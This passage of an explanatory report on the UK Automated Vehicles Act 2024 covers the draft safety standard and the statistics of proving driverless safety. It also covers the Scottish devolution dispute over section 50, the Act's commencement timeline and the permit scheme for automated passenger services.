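The Act allows a higher standard, but the draft sets one "equivalent" to that of careful and competent human drivers. The department argued that this is already better than average and that nobody has defined a higher standard. It also wanted to match a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, which uses almost the same wording and could come into force in early 2027. It said extra British requirements would slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits. But it also cited research by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

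The department cited research by the American operator Waymo as evidence that the technology can do well. Over 56.7 million miles with no human driver, up to January 2025, Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The department accepted that one company's results in the United States might not carry over to Britain. If they did, an "equivalent" standard could require less than the best vehicles already achieve. The department's evidence can't show whether it would, because the department gave no estimate of how much safer a careful and competent driver is than an average one.

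The draft contains no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. The department gave several reasons:

- British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term.
- Risk varies between types of road, and problems at some police forces have made local collision figures unreliable.
- Collision figures become available only after vehicles have been in use, too late for the decision to authorise them.

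ITS UK, an association of more than 200 members in transport technology, supported the draft as a sensible foundation. But in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), it also asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements, much of which recommendation 6 would have provided. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and by early December the government did not appear to have published a response or a final statement.

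### How many miles a measurement would take

The Commissions knew that safety would be hard to measure. In a footnote, they gave 8.8 billion miles as the distance automated vehicles would have to cover before anyone could be 95% confident that their death rate was 20% below the American average. They took the figure from a 2016 paper by two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, but misstated what the figure referred to.

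In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet must travel without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They also asked how far it must travel for researchers to estimate its death rate to within 20%. Researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the American rate takes 8.8 billion miles. This is the figure in the Commissions' footnote.

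The third question was how far a fleet must travel to show that it is safer than human drivers. If H is the human death rate and A is the improvement, the distance is

n = (1 − A)H × (z / AH)²

where z depends on how much certainty is required. For a 20% improvement and 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and the answer is about 5 billion miles. But a fleet that really was 20% safer would then have only an even chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 80% increases z to 2.487 and the distance to about 11 billion miles.

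The distance needed in Britain would be more than twice as long, because deaths are rarer there. The last column below uses the same formulas with Baroness Bowles's figure of five deaths per billion miles.

| What the fleet must show | Miles at the US rate | Miles at the British rate |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than human drivers', if nobody dies | 275 million | 600 million |
| Its death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 19 billion |
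| 20% fewer deaths, with a 50% chance of detecting it | 5 billion | 11 billion |
| 20% fewer deaths, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 25 billion |

The mistake in the footnote does not affect the Commissions' argument, because every version of the comparison takes billions of miles. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would need about 50 years to drive 25 billion miles. A larger improvement would take fewer miles to demonstrate. The formula gives about 2.5 billion miles to show that deaths had halved, although only about six deaths would be expected over that distance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's method for relying on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are so few.

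Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a change in their rates can be detected much sooner. At American rates, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles of driving would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in reported injuries, and 65 million miles would give the same chance for reported crashes. The fleet of 10,000 cars would drive 161 million miles in about four months, but a pilot of 100 cars would take 32 years. British rates would change these figures somewhat. Official statistics also miss many minor injuries and crashes, so a company that recorded every bump would look worse than it should. Still, the department's objection to a numerical benchmark is strong for the first pilots and becomes much weaker once thousands of vehicles are in service.

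The word "equivalent" creates a further problem, because no amount of driving can prove that a fleet is exactly as safe as its benchmark. In the formula, the required distance grows without limit as the improvement approaches zero. Kalra and Paddock mention testing instead whether the fleet is no more than some small amount worse. Somebody would have to choose that amount, and the draft does not specify it. The draft also gives no casualty rate for careful and competent drivers, and accident statistics do not separate them from other drivers.

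### From monitoring to authorisation

The Commissions would have agreed with the department that collision figures cannot decide whether to authorise a vehicle. HORIBA MIRA, an engineering company, had told them that before deployment a safety standard could only be "a guiding philosophy". They accepted this and expected the standard to matter mainly after deployment, when the in-use regulator would compare automated vehicles with human drivers. After a fatal crash, the regulator could use the comparison to reassure the public that the vehicles were still safer overall. If the vehicles consistently fell short, the regulator would suspend their authorisation until they improved.

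The department has reversed the emphasis by writing the draft primarily to guide the Secretary of State in applying the self-driving test. It treats use by the in-use regulator as a possible extra. Its objection that collision figures arrive too late is therefore sound for authorisation, but is not a reason to reject a measurable standard after deployment. The narrower purpose also means that the principles do not cover safety while a vehicle hands control back to the user-in-charge, which the department leaves to other parts of the framework. The Commissions wanted the regulator to consider what happens after a handover, and cases where people wrongly believe that the vehicle is driving itself.

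Section 38 preserves part of the original plan. Recommendation 19 would have given the in-use regulator a statutory duty to collect data and assess it against the published standard. Under section 38, the Secretary of State must monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles, including how far it is consistent with the statement of safety principles, and publish a report every year. Under the draft, this monitoring will cover both aims in section 2, so the reports should address whether the vehicles match careful and competent drivers and whether they make British roads safer.

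The reports could therefore contain the comparison the Commissions wanted, but neither the Act nor the draft sets a figure that would count as failure. A poor report on the whole fleet is not in itself a ground for withdrawing any vehicle's authorisation. Respondents to the call for evidence had suggested measures such as injuries, near misses and compliance with road rules, each relative to the distance travelled. In June 2026 the department was still deciding which to use.

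## How the Act applies in Scotland, and when its parts take effect

All of the Act applies in Scotland except one new offence and the section 93 power over digital traffic orders. The Commissions wanted a single scheme for Great Britain, which required the UK Parliament to legislate on matters that the Scottish Parliament can also decide. The UK and Scottish governments agreed on nearly everything, but not on section 50, which lets UK ministers change how existing traffic law applies to a user-in-charge.

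### One scheme, three governments

The Scotland Act 1998 reserves some subjects to the UK Parliament. The rest are devolved, which means the Scottish Parliament can legislate on them. The subject matter of the Road Traffic Act 1988, including technical standards for vehicles, is reserved. Taxi licensing is devolved, and policing and criminal justice generally are too.

Some driving offences are reserved and others are devolved. The Scottish Parliament's *Report on the Legislative Consent Memorandum and Supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum* quotes the Commissions' examples. Most offences in the 1988 Act are reserved, but motorway speed limits and the offence of failing to comply with a road sign are devolved. Some civil penalties for traffic contraventions are devolved in Wales.

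If the UK Parliament had granted immunity only for reserved offences, a user-in-charge whose car drove carelessly at 80 miles an hour on a Scottish motorway would have been immune from prosecution for careless driving but not for speeding. The Commissions did not think the public could understand such a partial immunity, so they recommended a uniform scheme, to be agreed by the UK, Scottish and Welsh governments (Recommendation 1).

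The UK Parliament can legislate on devolved matters, but by convention it does not normally do so without the Scottish Parliament's consent. It also seeks consent when a bill gives Scottish ministers new functions or changes their existing ones.

### The dispute over clause 50

UK ministers wrote to the Scottish Government about consent on 6 November 2023, two days before they introduced the bill. They thought consent was required only for passenger permits and for a power in clause 40 to make public authorities report incidents. Lord Davies of Gower repeated this position to the Lords in February, according to Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* (2024).

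In its *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2023), lodged on 20 December, the Scottish Government made no recommendation. It complained that there had been "no meaningful engagement" on the details before the bill appeared. It also argued that clauses 46 to 51, on the legal position of the user-in-charge, required consent.

By 29 February 2024 the Scottish Government had decided its position, and its *Supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2024) advised the Scottish Parliament to consent to everything that needed consent except clause 50. Scottish ministers supported the immunity, largely because it followed the Commissions' review, and accepted that it should work in the same way throughout Great Britain. They had no objection in principle to clause 50's power to clarify older laws, but they objected that UK ministers could use it to amend devolved legislation, including Acts of the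 Scottish Parliament, without asking or consulting anyone in Scotland.

This reflected a disagreement about the clause's purpose. The UK government said the clause was meant to regulate the use of automated vehicles, a reserved matter, and that any effect on devolved offences was incidental. The Scottish Government replied that the reserved subject was narrower, covering minimum standards for the safe use of vehicles. It added that removing liability for an offence could not be incidental in clauses written to remove liability. This second point is persuasive for an offence such as speeding on a motorway, but not decisive, because the UK government could still answer that the immunity as a whole belongs to a reserved scheme.

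*UK Automated Vehicles Bill* (Hyslop, 2024) is an exchange of letters between the Scottish transport secretary and her UK counterpart, Anthony Browne. Hyslop wrote on 22 February that her officials had sought a concession without success, so she would recommend withholding consent to clause 50. Browne replied on 13 March that his government's position had not changed. He expected to use the clause's power where an offence does not refer to a "driver", leaving it unclear whether the immunity applies, or where better technology justifies moving a responsibility from the human to the ASDE. He pointed out that the clause allowed changes only to whether, how or in what circumstances a law applies to a user-in-charge.

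Browne also refused a clause requiring a review of the legislation after a set period. He said the yearly report on vehicles' performance already met the need. Hyslop correctly answered that a report on how vehicles perform is not a review of how the law works. The Act does not require such a review.

Members of the Scottish Parliament's transport committee asked whether UK ministers could set a different bus-lane fine for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars. A Scottish official said that was "exactly what clause 50 could do". The wording seems wide enough, since it covers "how" a law applies, but the example is less likely than it sounds. The immunity extends to penalty charges, so a user-in-charge would not normally pay if the car strayed into a bus lane. Ministers would first have to restore the liability and then set a different amount. They could not use the power to change what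 ordinary drivers pay.

Another committee, which examines delegated powers, suggested giving Scottish ministers the power as well, or at least requiring their consent. The transport committee agreed in principle but said it could not settle a legal dispute about the limits of devolution. It was disappointed that the governments had failed to agree when they differed so little on policy.

The Scottish Parliament's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) show that on 16 April 2024 members agreed, without a recorded division, to a motion listing the clauses they consented to. The motion omitted clause 50, so members withheld consent to that clause without passing a separate motion against it.

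The Scottish National Party MP Gavin Newlands, supported by Plaid Cymru, made a last attempt in the Commons on 1 May to limit the power. His amendment 6 would have required ministers to get the consent of the Scottish Parliament and the Welsh Senedd before using it on devolved matters, while amendment 7 would have required only consultation. Newlands welcomed Browne's promises to work with the Scottish Government but said they could not bind Browne's successors. He expected a change of government within about six months, and it came in July.

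The final Act includes neither requirement. Under section 97, UK ministers must consult representative organisations of their choice before making regulations. If the regulations amend an Act of the Scottish Parliament, both Houses at Westminster must approve them, but the Scottish Parliament has no vote.

As enacted, section 50 covers only laws passed or made by 24 May 2024, the last day of that parliamentary session, although the Scottish Government's memorandum had described the power as covering laws made before or after the bill. A Transport Scotland official had worried that UK ministers might alter a low emission zone that Scotland had introduced for good reasons. Ministers could not use section 50 to amend an order made after that date to create a zone, but they could still amend the older legislation behind it. Under section 51, newer laws are subject to the immunity unless they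 clearly provide otherwise, so the Scottish Parliament can make some exceptions within its powers.

### How far section 50 follows recommendation 45

The Commissions had proposed a similar power. Recommendation 45 covered the duties a user-in-charge would keep, such as insurance, roadworthiness, parking, loading and children's seat belts, and would have let ministers adapt the lists of offences by regulation. A Scottish official told the transport committee that she understood the aim was to deal with gaps as they appeared.

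Section 50 serves the same purpose. Browne's example of a responsibility that might move to the ASDE was roadworthiness, one of the duties the Commissions had discussed. But the Act has no lists to adapt, because section 47 gives immunity from any offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". To move a responsibility, ministers can therefore amend the underlying traffic laws, some of which are Scottish. The power comes from recommendation 45, but its form made the constitutional problem worse. The recommendation also does not justify leaving out consultation, since the Commissions had wanted the governments to design the scheme together.

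### Points of Scots criminal law

Recommendation 49 dealt with a defence for a user-in-charge who cannot respond to a transition demand because of a medical emergency. The Act contains no such defence. Someone who has a stroke during the transition period still loses the immunity when that period ends. The court would then have to apply the general criminal law, and the defences based on loss of consciousness or control differ between Scotland and England. Regulations under section 50 could perhaps deal with the problem by changing the circumstances in which an offence applies.

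Section 55 carries out recommendation 66 by making clear that the existing offence of tampering with a vehicle's mechanism covers self-driving equipment and its software. The section applies in Scotland as well as in England and Wales, whereas recommendation 67, on taking vehicles without permission, concerned only the law of England and Wales.

Recommendations 68 and 69 led to a more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A person commits it by dangerously interfering with a vehicle, road or traffic sign and so causing an authorised vehicle to commit a traffic infraction that kills or seriously injures someone. The offence does not extend to Scotland because it builds on section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988, which does not apply there either. Scottish prosecutors would have to charge the same conduct under common law offences such as culpable homicide or culpable and reckless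 conduct.

Section 93 also does not apply in Scotland, at the Scottish Government's request. UK ministers offered Scottish ministers the same power to make authorities supply traffic orders digitally, but the Scottish Government preferred to prepare its own legislation. Hyslop saw advantages in the UK database, which Scottish councils could use free of charge, but said it needed more work because some Scottish traffic orders are different. Until Scotland has an equivalent duty, a self-driving car crossing into Scotland may have less complete information about speed limits and closed roads.

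### What is in force

When the bill became law, ministers hoped to see self-driving vehicles on the roads in 2026. In its guide *Why is the AV Act important?*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard wondered how much priority the Act would have after the 2024 election, because the new Transport Secretary, Louise Haigh, had expressed reservations during the bill's passage. In June 2025 the government announced that it would bring pilots of driverless passenger services forward to spring 2026, but that the full scheme would not operate until the second half of 2027.

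Ministers have brought the Act into force in stages.

| Date | Provisions |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | Part 7: general definitions, territorial extent and the procedure for making regulations |
| 1 January 2026 | Sections 55 and 56, on tampering and unsuitable parts, which now cover software; section 78 and parts of sections 88 and 89, for limited purposes such as making regulations |
| 15 May 2026 | Most of Part 5, on passenger permits; section 93, on digital traffic orders in England and Wales |

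The rest of the Act was not in force on 12 June 2026, and no further commencement order appeared to have been made by early December. The provisions not in force include all of Part 1, the user-in-charge's immunity, the offence of using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight, the new police powers and the system for investigating incidents. Nobody in Great Britain can yet legally be a user-in-charge. A person who lets a car steer itself is still its driver and can be prosecuted for what it does.

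The marketing rules will probably come next. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), regulations on the restricted terms take effect on 7 January 2027. They can apply before any vehicle is authorised. To cover this gap, the Act treats vehicles listed under the 2018 Act as authorised for marketing purposes until the new system replaces that list.

Much of the remaining work consists of regulations. The main subjects are:

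- what vehicles and ASDEs must do to obtain and keep an authorisation, including the rules on transition demands (sections 5 to 7)
- how companies apply, and whether they can appeal against a refusal (section 11)
- licences for NUIC operators (sections 12 and 13)
- the data that companies must collect and share (sections 14 and 42)
- the maximum financial penalties (section 36)
- the treatment of seized vehicles (section 58) and the detailed working of incident investigations (Part 3)
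- changes to technical approval (section 91)

The Department for Transport sought evidence on this framework from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* records. Simmons & Simmons wrote in July that much of the scheme still depended on regulations.

Ministers cannot yet authorise any car, even one that could pass the self-driving test, because Parliament must first approve the statement of safety principles. Otherwise, they would be applying a standard that Parliament had not seen.

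Before ministers can assess a vehicle, the statement must be approved, and they must bring Part 1 into force and make regulations ensuring that every authorised vehicle has an ASDE. An authorisation takes effect when they enter it in a public register. A vehicle with nobody at the wheel will also need a licensed operator, so it must wait for the licensing scheme too.

### Passenger permits

Passenger permits can start earlier because they do not depend on authorisation. Taxi and private hire law is written for services with a driver whom a council can check and license. Recommendation 61 proposed interim permits for driverless services, so that regulators could gather evidence before designing permanent rules. Part 5 of the Act adopts the idea. Taxi, private hire and bus legislation does not apply to a service while the company operates within its permit. The vehicle must be designed to travel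 autonomously or be used in a trial to develop such vehicles.

The granting authority depends on the country and the kind of service.

| Service | Who grants the permit | Whose consent is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Like a taxi or private hire car, in England | Secretary of State | Each taxi and private hire licensing authority in the area |
| Like a taxi or private hire car, in Scotland | Scottish ministers | Each taxi and private hire licensing authority in the area |
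| Like a bus, in England | Secretary of State | Transport for London in the capital, or the franchising authority where a franchising scheme applies |
| Like a bus, in Scotland | Secretary of State | The local transport authority, where it has a franchising framework |

In Wales, Welsh ministers grant permits for taxi-like services. According to Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance*, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs the scheme in England and also runs it for bus-like services in Scotland and Wales.

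A driverless taxi service in Glasgow would therefore need both a permit from Scottish ministers and the city council's consent. One that carried passengers on both sides of the border would need permits from both the UK and Scottish governments. A driverless version of CAVForth, the automated bus pilot that linked Ferrytoll in Fife with Edinburgh Park, would count as a bus service, so the Secretary of State would decide on its permit. Scottish ministers would at most be consulted, as a traffic authority.

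An authority whose consent is required has six weeks to reply. If it does not answer, or refuses without giving written reasons, the Act treats it as having agreed. A council therefore cannot block a service by doing nothing, but it can do so by refusing with written reasons. The government granting the permit must also consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that the service is likely to affect substantially. Official guidance for councils, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), appeared on 31 March. The Scottish Government warned in 2024 that permit fees could not pay for councils' work on consent decisions.

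Lightwood (2026) announced the detailed regulations on 23 April in a ministerial statement, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* (2026) gives the main terms. A permit can last up to five years, but the first pilots will receive permits of about 12 to 18 months. Operators can apply for renewal between six and two months before expiry, and the department will not charge fees for now. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that a House of Lords committee drew the regulations to the House's special attention on 19 May.

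Recommendation 62 concerned enforcement. Section 84 and Schedule 6 provide for compliance notices and financial penalties when a permit holder breaks the permit's conditions, but section 84 was still not in force in June 2026. Until it comes into force, the strongest sanctions under Part 5 are suspending or withdrawing a permit where regulations allow it.

### The London service

A permit under Part 5 exempts an automated passenger service from the ordinary licensing laws, but a company can comply with those laws instead. Burges Salmon's description of permits as necessary for any automated service that resembles a taxi, private hire car or bus is therefore too broad. A service with a licensed driver on board can meet the ordinary rules whatever software helps with the driving. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, and the ride-hailing company Uber launched a service in London on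 3 September 2026 using private hire licences, with a driver in the car.

The companies could in principle have obtained a permit, since Part 5 covers trials, but it would have brought little benefit. They would have needed the consent of Transport for London, the licensing authority, and according to Digital Policy Alert a safety driver must hold a taxi or private hire licence even under a permit. The car also does not travel autonomously in the Act's sense while the driver is watching the road and ready to intervene. To remove the driver before the full scheme begins, the companies will need a permit for the service and separate approval to use the car, because a permit does not exempt them from the rest of road traffic law.
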